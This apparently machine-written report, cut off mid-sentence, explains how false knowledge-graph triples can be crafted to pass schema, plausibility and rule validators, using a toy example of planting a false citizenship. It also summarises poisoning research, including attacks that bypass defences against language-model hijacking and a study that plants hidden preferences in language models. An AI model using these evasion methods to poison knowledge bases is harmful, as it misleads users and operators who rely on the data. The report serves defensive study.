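# False knowledge graph triples crafted to pass schema and plausibility checks

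## Knowledge graphs and the checks applied to new facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, which can be people, places, films, proteins or anything else with an identifier. Each fact is a triple, written (head entity, relation, tail entity). In (Porto, cityIn, Portugal), the relation cityIn links Porto to Portugal. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, 2024) formally defines a graph as a set of triples taken from E × R × E, where E is the set of entities and R the set of relations. Search engines, question-answering systems and recommenders use these graphs, which can be very large. *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) reports that Freebase, a public graph of general facts, had around 1.2 billion triples and more than 80 million entities.

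Most entities also have a type, or class, which the graph usually stores as another triple, such as (Porto, type, City). A triple is type-correct if its head and tail have the types expected for its relation. For citizenOf, the head should be a person and the tail a country.

Nobody can read every new fact before it enters a graph of this size. Facts come from volunteers, bulk imports and programs that extract them from text, and all of these sources introduce errors. Operators therefore use validators, which are automatic checks that accept or reject a triple before a system uses it. Common validators apply a schema, a plausibility score from a machine-learning model, or logical rules. They all compare the new triple with the graph's existing contents, or with someone's description of what those contents should look like, rather than with the world. A false triple can therefore pass every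 validator the operator uses, and this report calls such a triple a conforming false triple. Researchers disagree about whether validators make it harder to write one deliberately or only give the writer a specification to follow.

### A toy graph

Five entities are enough to illustrate each check. Ben is a Person, Porto and Lyon are Cities, and Portugal and France are Countries. The graph contains (Porto, cityIn, Portugal) and (Lyon, cityIn, France). Ben was born in Porto and is a citizen only of Portugal, but the graph records neither fact. An attacker wants the graph to contain (Ben, citizenOf, France).

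### Schema checks

Many knowledge graphs use RDF, a standard format for triples on the web. RDF by itself lets anyone link anything to anything, so the constraints have to come from a separate document. The usual language for writing them is SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language. As Pareti and Konstantinidis (2021), in *A Review of SHACL*, explain, a SHACL document is a set of shapes, and each shape has a target (which entities to check) and constraints (what must hold for them). A shape for people in the toy graph takes a few lines:

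```
ex:PersonShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Person ;
  sh:property [ sh:path ex:citizenOf ; sh:class ex:Country ; sh:minCount 1 ] ;
  sh:property [ sh:path ex:bornIn ; sh:class ex:City ; sh:maxCount 1 ] .
```

A schema can require every person to have at least one citizenship, and each citizenship to point to a country. It can also limit a person to one birthplace, which must be a city. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a working draft, defines these types of constraint; the latest finished version of the standard dates from 2017.

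The triple (Ben, citizenOf, Lyon) fails because Lyon is a City, not a Country. The triple (Ben, citizenOf, France) is false but passes. It also clears an existing violation, because Ben previously had no recorded citizenship and the minimum is one.

The limit on birthplaces allows whichever triple is added first. If the attacker adds (Ben, bornIn, Lyon) while the graph has no birthplace for Ben, the count is one and the check passes. When somebody later adds the true (Ben, bornIn, Porto), the count rises to two and the validator reports a violation. As sh:maxCount is defined, the violation is reported for Ben and does not identify which city is wrong.

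An attacker with write access can make a false triple type-correct by adding a false type, because a SHACL processor looks up an entity's type in the same graph that it is checking. For example, adding (Lyon, type, Country) makes (Ben, citizenOf, Lyon) type-correct, unless another constraint forbids a thing to be both a city and a country. Pareti and Konstantinidis point out that all but one of SHACL's constraints do not apply to triples whose relation the SHACL document never mentions. The exception, sh:closed, limits an entity to a fixed list of relations, but only in triples where that entity is the head. The processor reports violations without changing the data, so the operators have to decide whether a violation blocks the triple.

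### Plausibility scores

A knowledge graph embedding is a model that represents each entity and relation as a vector, a list of numbers, and computes a plausibility score for any triple from those vectors. It can rank France against Portugal as the completion of (Ben, citizenOf, ?), which a schema cannot do because both are countries. Researchers developed such models for link prediction, the task of filling gaps in a graph, in which the model ranks all entities by how well they complete a triple.

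Bordes and colleagues introduced the simplest widely used model, TransE. It treats a relation as a step from one point to another. If (h, r, t) holds, then starting at the vector for h and adding the vector for r should lead close to the vector for t. The score is minus the distance left over:

score(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

In *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015), a score of zero means a perfect fit and a large negative score means a poor one. Some authors drop the minus sign, as in the survey *Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2025), so a lower score means a more likely triple.

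Give the toy graph these two-dimensional vectors: Ben (1, 0), citizenOf (0, 1), France (1, 1.1), Portugal (1.2, 1) and Lyon (3, 0). Ben plus citizenOf is (1, 1). France lies 0.1 away from that point, so the false triple scores −0.1. Portugal lies 0.2 away, so the true one scores −0.2. Lyon is off by 2 in one direction and 1 in the other, a distance of √5, and scores about −2.24. (Real TransE vectors have many more dimensions, and training keeps every entity vector at length 1, which the toy vectors ignore.)

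An operator turns the score into a validator by picking a cutoff. At −0.5, the validator accepts France and Portugal and rejects Lyon. At −0.15, it accepts France but rejects Portugal. No cutoff accepts Portugal and rejects France.

How could the false triple come out ahead? The answer is in the training. For each recorded triple the program makes a corrupted copy by swapping the head or the tail for a random entity. It then adjusts the vectors to shrink the loss

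max(0, γ + d(h + r, t) − d(h′ + r, t′))

where d is distance, the primes mark the corrupted copy, and γ is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the corrupted triple sits at least γ farther off than the recorded one. In a graph with thousands of entities, a random replacement for the tail of a citizenship triple will seldom be a country. So training puts heavy pressure on the vectors to separate countries from everything else, and much less on them to separate France from Portugal. Where Ben ends up depends on whatever else the graph records about him. If most of that ties him to French employers and French colleagues, then Ben plus citizenOf may well land near France.

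Bordes and colleagues tested TransE on FB15k, a sample of Freebase with 14,951 entities. They removed one end of a true triple and ranked every entity as a replacement, leaving out any other entity that also completed a triple in the data. The right entity ranked in the top ten 47.1% of the time. So in more than half of the tests, at least ten entities that the data did not link scored above the true answer. A few of the triples formed with those entities may be true but unrecorded, but most must be false. On WordNet, a graph of word meanings, the right entity ranked in the top ten 89.2% of the time.

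TransE is an early model, and later ones rank better. *LLMAtKGE* (2025), a paper on attacking embeddings, targets TransE and three other classical models, DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE. DistMult multiplies the vectors together element by element. ComplEx does something similar with complex numbers, so that a relation can run in one direction only. ConvE passes the head and relation through a small convolutional network. All four models compute the score from patterns in recorded triples.

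### Mined rules

Rules express such patterns in readable form. A rule has a body, which lists conditions, and a head, which follows from them. The toy graph has one:

bornIn(x, c) ∧ cityIn(c, y) ⇒ citizenOf(x, y)

One example of a rule is that a person born in a city is a citizen of the country that city is in. Like nearly all useful rules, it has exceptions. Experts can write rules by hand, but programs can also mine them from the graph. *AMIE* (Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues, 2013) presents one of the best-known of these programs and describes two uses of rules that are relevant to a validator. Rules can predict facts missing from the graph, and they can help find errors, such as an unrelated person listed as a child's father.

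Rule miners score each rule to estimate how far it can be trusted. The support of a rule is the number of distinct (x, y) pairs for which the graph contains both the body and the head. Its standard confidence is the support divided by the number of pairs that satisfy the body, whether or not the graph also contains the head. *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same ratio to estimate the probability that a rule's prediction is correct. Head coverage is the support divided by the number of facts that use the head relation, so it measures how much of that relation the rule accounts for. Thresholds can be low. For example, *Rule2Text* (2025) keeps AMIE's defaults of 0.1 for both head coverage and standard confidence.

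An enlarged version of the toy graph adds ten other people, each with a recorded birthplace in a city whose country is also recorded. The graph lists the matching citizenship for six of them, a different citizenship for one, and no citizenship for three. In this version, the rule has support 6 and standard confidence 6/10, or 0.6.

Ben is not among the ten, because the graph has no birthplace for him. The rule makes no prediction about him, so (Ben, citizenOf, France) is already rule-consistent. The attacker can strengthen the case for this triple by adding a second false one, (Ben, bornIn, Lyon). Lyon is a city in France, so the body now matches and the rule predicts that Ben is a citizen of France. With both triples in the graph, the mined statistics also improve, to support 7 and confidence 7/11 (about 0.64), because Ben is one more person who fits the pattern.

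The helper triple must also pass the validators. Its types are correct, and because no other birthplace is recorded, it stays within the limit of one. The toy example has no vector for bornIn, so the triple's plausibility score is undetermined.

| Triple | True? | Type check | Plausibility score | Birthplace rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Ben, citizenOf, Lyon) | No | Fails | −2.24 | Makes no such prediction |
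| (Ben, citizenOf, France) | No | Passes | −0.1 | Predicts it once (Ben, bornIn, Lyon) is in the graph |
| (Ben, citizenOf, Portugal) | Yes | Passes | −0.2 | Would predict it if the graph held (Ben, bornIn, Porto) |

### Why a missing fact is not a false one

The triple (Ben, citizenOf, Portugal) is true but missing from the graph. Large graphs have many such gaps, so most of them follow the open-world assumption, under which a triple that is not in the graph may be true or false. A check that follows this assumption can't reject an attacker's triple just because it is absent. Galárraga and colleagues sort the possible facts for a relation into four groups: true and recorded, true and unrecorded, false and known to be false, and false without any sign of it in the graph. The third group is empty in graphs like YAGO and DBpedia because they store only positive statements, and so have no entries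 such as "Ben is not French."

A validator cannot use the graph to confirm a new triple, whether it is true or false. If it rejected every triple it could not confirm, it would exclude the triple naming Portugal along with the one naming France, and the graph could gain only facts that it already implied.

SHACL treats the data as complete, so it can fail a graph for lacking a required fact, but this gives no ground for rejecting a fact that somebody has just added. *SHACL validation in the presence of ontologies* (Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus, 2026) gives the example of a graph that records Linda as having a pet bird. Linda fails a constraint that requires pet owners to have a pet, because no triple uses the relation hasPet for her. She passes only if the validator is also given the rule that pet birds are pets. In the toy graph, the requirement of at least one citizenship helped the attacker.

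The same difficulty arises when rule miners count a rule's failures. In the enlarged toy graph, standard confidence counts three people against the birthplace rule only because the graph lacks their citizenship. Galárraga and colleagues proposed a compromise, the partial completeness assumption (PCA), which says that if the graph has at least one value of a relation for an entity, it has all of them. PCA confidence therefore leaves out people with no recorded citizenship. In the toy graph it is 6/7, or about 0.86, compared with 0.6 for standard confidence.

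The two measures can be very far apart. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics lists a rule that AMIE mined from a sample of YAGO2, under which a person who was born and died in a place also lives there. Its standard confidence is 4.62% and its PCA confidence is 100%. A high PCA confidence also doesn't guarantee good predictions. *RDF2Rules* (2015) cites another AMIE rule with a PCA confidence of 85.38%, but only 13.33% of its predictions were correct. Galárraga and colleagues acknowledged that rules "can only yield hypotheses about possible facts", so a rule's prediction is not enough for a validator to confirm that a triple is true.

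Embedding models have the same problem because they are trained on corrupted triples as negative examples. Sharma and colleagues describe the standard method, which can use any triple absent from the graph as a negative example. If the graph records that someone else is a citizen of Portugal, randomly replacing the head can produce (Ben, citizenOf, Portugal), and training will then lower the score of a true fact. The same can happen to the false triple (Ben, citizenOf, France), but only until the attacker adds it to the graph. It then becomes a positive example, and the next round of training raises its score.

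### Attacks and how researchers measure them

Poisoning means adding, changing or deleting stored data so that a system trained on it or retrieving from it gives wrong answers. Most of the attacks on embeddings that Sharma and colleagues survey alter the graph to raise or lower a particular fact's plausibility score. Adding Ben's two false triples is poisoning of this kind.

How well an attacker can prepare depends on their access to the system. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* summarises a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, in which a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker has only limited access. The arithmetic on Ben's vectors was a white-box exercise because it needed the vectors. An attacker without them can train a surrogate, which is a copy or approximation of the target graph or model, and test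 triples on it. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, or can probe it, and designs the attack to pass it.

Papers define "black-box" differently. In *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), the attacker cannot see the source documents or any part of the system, and has to guess the relevant entities and relations from the targeted questions.

Papers also define "targeted" differently. *GraphRAG under Fire* calls an attack targeted if it aims at a specific wrong answer chosen in advance, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. *RAG Safety* (2025), reviewing earlier work on graphs, calls an attack targeted if it degrades predictions for chosen entities or relations, and untargeted if it is aimed at the graph as a whole. An attack meant to make a system name any wrong country for Ben's citizenship, not France in particular, is therefore targeted under the *RAG Safety* definition but untargeted under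 the one in *GraphRAG under Fire*.

Embeddings are usually evaluated by link prediction. The evaluator takes a set of true triples, hides one end of each, ranks all entities by score and records the rank of the correct one. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank over these tests. HIT@k (also written Hits@k) is the share of tests in which the correct entity is among the first k. For the query (Ben, citizenOf, ?) in the toy graph, the embedding ranks France first with a score of −0.1, Portugal second with −0.2, Ben himself third with −1 and Lyon last. The correct answer is Portugal, so the reciprocal rank is 1/2, and the query is a miss for HIT@1 but a success for HIT@3. An attack that pushed Portugal down to fourth place would cut the reciprocal rank to 1/4.

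A fall in MRR shows that true answers have dropped in the ranking, but not what replaced them. Bordes and colleagues recommend a "filtered" ranking, which leaves out other candidates that already form triples in the data, so that ranking one true answer above another does not count as an error. The filter has to use the clean data. If an evaluator filters with the poisoned graph, the planted triple (Ben, citizenOf, France) drops out of the list, Portugal moves up to first place, and the attack seems to have done no harm.

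False triples can also do damage through language models. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program looks up material relevant to a user's question and puts it in the model's prompt. In KG-RAG, that material consists of triples from an existing knowledge graph, so a model that retrieves (Ben, citizenOf, France) may repeat it. In GraphRAG, a language model first builds the graph from a collection of documents, and the system then retrieves from that graph. The attacker in *GraphRAG under Fire* therefore adds text to the documents instead of editing triples directly.

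Ranks are of little use for such systems because users see one answer. For targeted attacks, researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. For attacks meant to cause general damage, they report the fall in overall accuracy. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) uses both measures, each for the corresponding kind of attack.

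## Whether validators help or hinder an attacker: the main views

The most pessimistic of the three main views is that a known check helps attackers by showing them what a false triple must look like to pass. A more hopeful view is that checks hinder attackers, because they stop careless edits and make careful ones require more knowledge and more supporting falsehoods. The third view is that people on both sides expect the wrong thing of validators, which test a triple's form, not its truth. Much of the experimental evidence comes from outside knowledge graphs, chiefly from work on poisoned training data, so part of the question is how far it applies to knowledge graphs.

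### A known check is one more line in the search

An attacker who can make only a few edits has to choose them well. Let G be the graph, P the set of triples that the attacker adds, and D the damage. D might be 1 if a question-answering system names France as Ben's country and 0 if it doesn't, or it might be the fall in MRR. With a budget of b triples and validators v₁, v₂ and so on, the attacker's problem is

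```
maximise     D(G ∪ P)
subject to   |P| ≤ b
             vᵢ(t, G ∪ P) = accept   for every triple t in P and every validator vᵢ
```

On a graph with no validators, an attacker can search for a false triple to insert without having to pass any checks. Each added validator rules out some candidates, and the attacker runs the same search over the rest.

Suppose the attacker may add one triple about Ben's citizenship and will settle for any wrong country. The toy graph offers five tails: Ben himself, Porto, Lyon, Portugal and France. The schema rules out Ben, Porto and Lyon, and a plausibility cutoff of −0.5 accepts both countries. Portugal is the true answer, so the attacker uses France. The checks don't hinder the attacker here, because they remove only the tails that aren't countries.

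Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, wrote attacks on classifiers in this form and found good approximate solutions. Data sanitisation means filtering anomalies out of a training set before training on it. In their main experiments the attacker adds poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean ones, the defender discards the most anomalous 5% of each class, and a linear classifier learns from the rest. The attacker's problem becomes

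```
maximise     L(θ̂; D_test)
subject to   |D_p| = ε|D_c|
             D_p ⊆ F_β
where        β = B(D_c ∪ D_p)   and   θ̂ = argmin_θ L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)
```

D_c is the clean data, D_p is the poison, and ε is the ratio of poison to clean data. L is the loss, a measure of error, and θ̂ is the set of parameters the classifier learns. F_β contains every example the filter would keep. Requiring the poison to lie inside F_β corresponds to requiring every validator to accept the attacker's triples, and ε|D_c| corresponds to the budget b.

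The symbol β stands for the filter's settings, which the defender computes from data that already includes the poison. An attacker can therefore shift the filter a little while trying to pass it. Graph validators have the same weakness. Ben's two false triples, for instance, raised the confidence of the birthplace rule.

Koh and colleagues tried five filters, including one that removes examples far from the centre of their class and one that removes examples far from their five nearest neighbours. The best attack raised the error of a spam detector trained on Enron emails from 3% to about 24%, whichever filter the defender used. The error of a classifier of IMDB film reviews rose from 12% to 29%.

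The method included placing poisoned examples close together. Each example then has close neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour filter keeps it even if the whole group lies far from the real data. This grouping need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that for common two-class linear models, two distinct examples, copied enough times, can produce any result that many scattered ones can. The proof assumes that the region the filter permits for each class stays fixed and is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. Making examples that pass the filters could also be quick. On Enron, the fastest of their three attacks took 27 seconds on two processor cores to reach 17% error, although the slowest took 286 minutes.

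Ben's two false triples support each other in a similar way. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on poisoned image-text pairs, describes this as a general gap in existing filters, which judge each pair separately even though the attack depends on the combined effect of many.

Later results mostly agree. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used poisoned training data to plant hidden preferences in language models. The attack survived 11 data-level defences, including a filter given a full description of it. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), a study of malware detectors, the poisoned files are all valid program files, much as a conforming false triple is valid under its schema. In one setting, the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time with no defence and between 88.5% and 93.1% of the time under six existing defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues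 (2025) used ample computing power to bypass 12 published defences against the misuse and hijacking of language models. They bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success near zero.

These systems differ a great deal from knowledge graphs, but in each one a defence did well until somebody designed an attack around it. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues raised the same worry about document retrieval in *TriShieldRAG* (2026), where they wrote that a single check gives an adaptive attacker "exactly one thing to study and evade".

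The formula also shows a limit on how much validators can help an attacker, because adding a constraint to a maximisation problem never raises the maximum. A validator that screens only the attacker's triples cannot make more damage possible than an unguarded graph would allow, since the attacker could have chosen the same conforming triples without it. It can help only by saving the attacker some wasted attempts or by leading the operator to trust whatever gets through.

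Real validators also screen everyone else's triples, so they can help an attacker. Koh and colleagues set aside attackers who place poison so that the filter discards good data, but the toy graph contains such a case. If the operator blocks triples that violate the one-birthplace limit, a false birthplace for Ben keeps the true one out, which leaves the attacker better off than with no validator.

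### Validators that return their reasons

Fuller validator output gives an attacker a more detailed template. A standard SHACL report identifies the entity that failed, the relation and the constraint. It has no record for an entity that passed, so a reader can't tell a pass from a check that never ran. *Evidence-Carrying Validation for Knowledge Graphs* (Fierro, 2026) describes Shifty, a validator that returns evidence for passes as well as failures. When a check passes, Shifty returns a satisfaction trace, which lists the triples that met the constraint. When a check fails, it returns a failure witness, which lists what is missing and which candidates came close.

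Fierro's worked example is a building's air-handling unit. A fault-detection program needs it to have three temperature sensors, each recorded as measuring in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The graph has all three sensors, but one has no recorded unit of measurement. The failure witness identifies that sensor, records that it has zero units of measurement where at least one is required, and shows that nothing else is wrong with it. The traces for the other two sensors show that both use Fahrenheit. A repair program can combine the witness and the traces to propose the missing triple, with Fahrenheit as its tail. On two collections of building data, producing such evidence for every check took a median of 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as returning only verdicts.

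Fierro has repair programs and language-model agents in mind and does not discuss attackers, so the use in an attack is inferred from the design, not from any published attack. The inference is short, because someone planting a false citizenship needs the same information as someone filling a gap honestly. For Ben, a failure witness would show that he has no recorded citizenship and needs at least one, with a country as its tail. Satisfaction traces for other people would show what accepted records look like.

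How much a validator's evidence helps an attacker depends on what the attacker can already see. If the shapes are public, the attacker can read the constraints and run a validator on a private copy, so the evidence mostly saves time. It matters more to someone who can submit triples and see the responses but cannot read the schema. That person learns very little from a bare rejection but can use a failure witness to work out what to change in the next attempt.

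### What a check costs the attacker

The experiments that support the template view also contain good evidence that checks limit attackers. None of the earlier poisoning methods that Koh and colleagues tested could evade the filters. One comparison isolates a filter that discards examples a trained model fits badly. An attack that ignored this filter reached only 10.0% error on Enron, while an attack of the same type, with a constraint added to keep the poisoned examples easy to fit, reached 23.7%. The filter therefore stopped most of the damage from the first attack but far less from the second.

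Removing the nearest-neighbour filter would have made no difference to the attacks, but the limit on distance from the class centre was "essential", because without it an attacker can change the model as much as they like. On a dataset of handwritten ones and sevens, the attack barely changed the error. Earlier work had proved that two of the distance filters together protect that dataset against small amounts of poison. When Koh and colleagues left out one of those two, poison equal to 1% of the data raised the error from 0.7% to 4%.

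Why do some checks bind so much more than others? For linear classifiers, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, proved an upper bound on the damage. In simplified notation it is

error after poisoning ≤ L(h_c) + ε · ℓ(Size(C))

Here h_c is the model trained on clean data, and L(h_c) is its loss. C is the set of examples the attacker may add, and Size(C) is the width of that set along the direction h_c uses to separate the two classes. The loss function ℓ grows with that width. A check lowers the bound only if it narrows C along that direction.

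On Enron, the best attacks raised the error from 2.9% to 34.8% without filters and from 3.2% to 28.8% with two distance filters, so the filters removed about a fifth of the added error. On some other datasets, the best attacks added less than four percentage points even without filters, mainly because the two classes were already far apart. The theorem does not cover graphs, but its idea of width helps in thinking about them. For Ben's citizenship, the direction that matters is which country the triple names, which is the one choice a type check does not narrow.

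A limit of one birthplace per person narrows the attacker's options, at least for people whose birthplace the graph already records. Suppose Ana is one of the ten other people in the enlarged toy graph, which records (Ana, bornIn, Porto) but no citizenship for her. The attacker wants to add (Ana, citizenOf, France), which is type-correct, but the birthplace rule predicts Portugal. For Ben, the attacker could make the rule predict France by adding a birthplace in Lyon, but the same addition would give Ana two birthplaces, so the validator would reject it. It would also reject any other false birthplace for Ana or the other nine people.

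The attacker could instead try to move the city, with (Porto, cityIn, France). If the schema allows each city only one country, this also fails, because the graph already places Porto in Portugal. If the schema has no such limit, the triple enters the graph, but the rule then predicts French citizenship for everyone born in Porto, not just the one woman, so more people are in a position to notice the error.

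To exploit the gap in Ben's record, the attacker has to know it exists. Anyone with read access can look it up. An attacker without it has to rely on a surrogate, which may be wrong, or on trial and error, which may leave a trail of rejected submissions. In their main tests, Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the clean data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. They also ran tests in which the defender used a different loss function or training method from the one the attacker expected. In those tests, the attacks stayed effective against four of the five filters, but the filter based on how well a model fits each example cut the damage significantly. That filter is the closest to a plausibility cutoff on triples, since both depend on a trained model that the attacker may have to guess.

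Crude attacks can fail against graph-based systems even without a special defence, and *GraphRAG under Fire* found GraphRAG more resistant to simple poisoning than ordinary document retrieval. But the argument for binding checks covers only attacks that add triples. An attacker who can also delete (Ana, bornIn, Porto) leaves Ana with no recorded birthplace, so a limit of one birthplace per person then accepts (Ana, bornIn, Lyon).

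### Form is not truth

Validators ordinarily check for rule violations, a more modest job than detecting deliberate falsehoods. *ANCHOR* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn reports on cyberattacks into a knowledge graph, and SHACL shapes to check the result. If a malware entry lacks a required hash algorithm, for instance, the system sends the violation report back to the model, which looks for the missing value. After three failed retries, the system keeps the entry and attaches a warning. On a large security schema, 5.2% of ANCHOR's output broke the rules, compared with 43.9% for the next best system.

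The schema rules cover identifiers, required values, value counts and datatypes, so if a report blames the wrong group for an attack, ANCHOR can turn the accusation into a compliant triple. Kim and colleagues measured correctness separately, by comparing the types and relations that the system assigned with labels agreed by three cybersecurity researchers. On the same schema, ANCHOR scored 0.73 for entities and 0.52 for relations, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of that shortfall comes from items that the system missed, so the scores don't measure the share of compliant triples that were wrong. They do show that a low violation rate is weak evidence of accuracy. Even a triple that matches the expert labels may be false, because the labels record only what a report means, and the report may be mistaken.

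Fierro makes the same point with the temperature sensor. Celsius and Fahrenheit would both satisfy the unmet requirement, so validation alone cannot show which is correct. The repair program picks Fahrenheit because the other sensors use it, which is a good guess for a building but could be wrong.

A type check can accept many false triples. Imagine a graph that contains only 4,500 people and 200 countries. If any of the 4,700 entities could be the head or the tail of citizenOf, there would be 4,700 × 4,700, or about 22.1 million, possible triples. The type check accepts the 4,500 × 200 = 900,000 that pair a person with a country. If each person has exactly one citizenship, 4,500 of those are true and 895,500 are false.

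If there is also a limit of one citizenship per person, and the graph correctly records the citizenship of 60% of the people, the limit blocks every false citizenship for those 2,700 people. Each of the other 1,800 can still receive any of 199 wrong countries, which leaves 1,800 × 199 = 358,200 false triples.

| Checks in force | False citizenship triples that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 22,085,500 |
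| Type check | 895,500 |
| Type check and one-citizenship limit | 358,200 |

The two checks exclude more than 98% of the false triples, but 199 in 200 of the new citizenship triples that would still pass are false. Which figure matters depends on where false triples come from. A faulty extraction program that filled in the tail at random would pick a country only 200 times in 4,700, so the type check would catch about 96% of its mistakes. An attacker would pick a country every time and pass the type check. Koh and colleagues observe that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, such as noise, whereas an attacker can coordinate false entries.

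The totals also matter less to an attacker who wants to insert one particular false triple, such as a false citizenship for a particular person. A limit of one citizenship per person blocks that triple if the graph already records a citizenship for them, but otherwise has no effect. Operators also can't impose such limits everywhere they would be useful. Many people have two citizenships, and a strict limit would reject the second even when it was true. The limit suits birthplaces better, since nobody has two.

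On this view, it makes little sense to praise or blame validators for what attackers do. Validators keep a graph usable by the programs that read it, and ANCHOR's results show that they can do this well. But it would be a mistake to treat a triple that passes validation as a fact that somebody has checked.

### What divides the views

The most direct way to test whether conformity weakens an attack is to run the same attack twice with the same budget, once with the validators in the search and once without, and compare the damage. A small difference would favour the template view, and a large one would favour the view that checks constrain attackers. The Enron comparison with and without filters comes close to this test, but it concerned emails and linear classifiers. If validators test only form, the difference should depend on whether a check restricts the answer under attack, as the birthplace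 limit does for Ana, or only what surrounds it.

Logical rules could help or hinder an attacker. In Ana's case, the birthplace rule at least gives an operator a reason to recheck a triple naming France, but in Ben's case an attacker can use the rule to support the lie. Whether rules expose more falsehoods than they spread will depend on how much a graph already records about the people and things attackers target.

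A third dispute is over whether better filters could separate false triples from true ones. The toy embedding scores France above Portugal, but a better model might rank them correctly. Koh and colleagues doubted that better anomaly detectors would solve the problem for classifiers, because for many natural distributions of data, even a perfect model of real examples would not stop an adversary from substantially skewing the statistics. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still describes defences as largely ineffective against some kinds of poison that look statistically normal. Optimists reply that an imperfect filter is still worth having if it forces the attacker to use weaker triples or many more of them.

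It may also be possible to build a check that an attacker cannot pass just by choosing the triple's form. Such a check would have to use information from outside the triple and its graph, such as a birth register in Ben's case. The same survey mentions defences that compare a model's outputs with outside sources, such as a biomedical knowledge graph. The triples in that graph then need checking too, and the comparison gives no protection if the attacker can write to both.

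## Does staying plausible weaken attacks on graph embeddings?

Whether staying plausible weakens an attack on knowledge graph embeddings seems to depend on the attacker's goal. Two attacks published in 2019 did not require the false triples to make sense, but later attacks have worked under plausibility limits or semantic constraints. Keeping the triples plausible probably makes an attack somewhat less effective when it adds one or two triples to push a true fact down the ranking, but seems to help when the aim is to push a false fact up.

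### Pulling an entity away from a true fact

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, tried to change the plausibility score of a triple missing from the graph, such as (Ben, citizenOf, Portugal). In their experiments, they lowered the score. The attacker could add or delete a fixed number of triples before the operator retrained the model. They tried to shift the vectors of entities rather than relations, because a relation appears in so many triples that a few edits hardly affect its vector.

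Their direct attack first works out which way to move the head's vector h so that the target's score f falls fastest:

ε* = −ε · ∂f(h, r, t)/∂h

Here ε is the size of the step. The attacker then looks for new triples about the same head that would pull its vector in that direction. Each candidate (h, rⱼ, tⱼ) gets a benefit score:

benefit = λ₂ · f(h + ε*, rⱼ, tⱼ) − λ₃ · f(h, rⱼ, tⱼ)

The first term is the candidate's plausibility score after the move, the second is its score now, and the λs are weights. The attacker adds the candidates with the highest benefit until the budget runs out. The attacker subtracts the same score that a plausibility validator would check.

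In the toy graph, Ben plus citizenOf is (1, 1) and Portugal is at (1.2, 1), so moving Ben to the left lowers the true triple's score fastest. Suppose the step is 0.5, both weights are 1, and the graph also contains Spain at (0.6, 1) and the river Douro at (−1, 1).

| Candidate | Score now | Score after the move | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Ben, citizenOf, Douro) | −2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| (Ben, citizenOf, Spain) | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
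| (Ben, citizenOf, France) | −0.1 | −0.51 | −0.41 |

Without validators, the attacker adds the triple about the river. Either a type check or a plausibility cutoff of −0.5 would reject that triple, so the attacker adds the one about Spain instead, and the estimated benefit drops from 0.5 to 0.3. The triple about France, the most plausible of the three, would leave Ben roughly where he is.

An attacker can sometimes avoid this loss. With these weights, a candidate's benefit can be at most 0.5, the size of the step. A country at (0.5, 1) would reach that maximum while scoring exactly −0.5, and in a graph with thousands of entities, an attacker may well find something similar. But a triple that already fits perfectly always has a benefit of −0.5, whatever its tail, so the most plausible triples are useless for this attack.

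Zhang and colleagues set no type constraint. They chose from all combinations of a relation and a tail, or from a sample of them to save time. They attacked 100 test triples from FB15k and 100 from WN18, a sample of WordNet. On WN18, adding six triples per target lowered TransE's HIT@10 from 0.70 to 0.53, while random triples about the same entities lowered it only to 0.68. On FB15k, adding eight per target lowered it from 0.49 to 0.42, while random ones lowered it to 0.46. They attribute the smaller drop on FB15k to its larger number of facts about each entity, which make the entity's vector harder to move. Choosing the triples for one target took 3.36 seconds on a laptop.

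They also admitted that a sanity check on the facts about the target's own entities might catch the direct attack. Their indirect attack therefore edits triples about entities K steps away, and relies on retraining to carry the shift back along the path. It ranks each possible edit by

ψ = benefit at the distant entity − λ · log(mean(n) + max(n))

where n is, in simplified form, the number of facts about each entity along the path. The second term penalises paths through well-connected entities, which hardly move when a neighbour does.

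The attack was supposed to be hard to detect because a checker would have to examine every entity within K steps of the target, and the number of entities grows exponentially with K. Even someone who found the bad triples was not supposed to be able to tell which fact they targeted. In the experiments, though, K was 1, and adding 20 triples per target on WN18 lowered TransE's HIT@10 only from 0.70 to 0.67. Adding 60 per target on FB15k lowered it only from 0.49 to 0.47. The argument also assumes that the checker starts from the target and works outwards. A validator that screens every triple on arrival can do so without identifying the target, so placing false triples farther from the target doesn't hide them from it.

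### Why implausible triples pull harder

Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, looked for the single most damaging triple to add. Their method, CRIAGE, keeps the target's tail and varies the head and the relation. On YAGO3-10, a graph with 123,170 entities and 37 relations, that leaves about 4.5 million candidates for each target, far too many to retrain a model for each one. They therefore derived an estimate of how far a false triple (h′, r′, t) moves the tail's vector:

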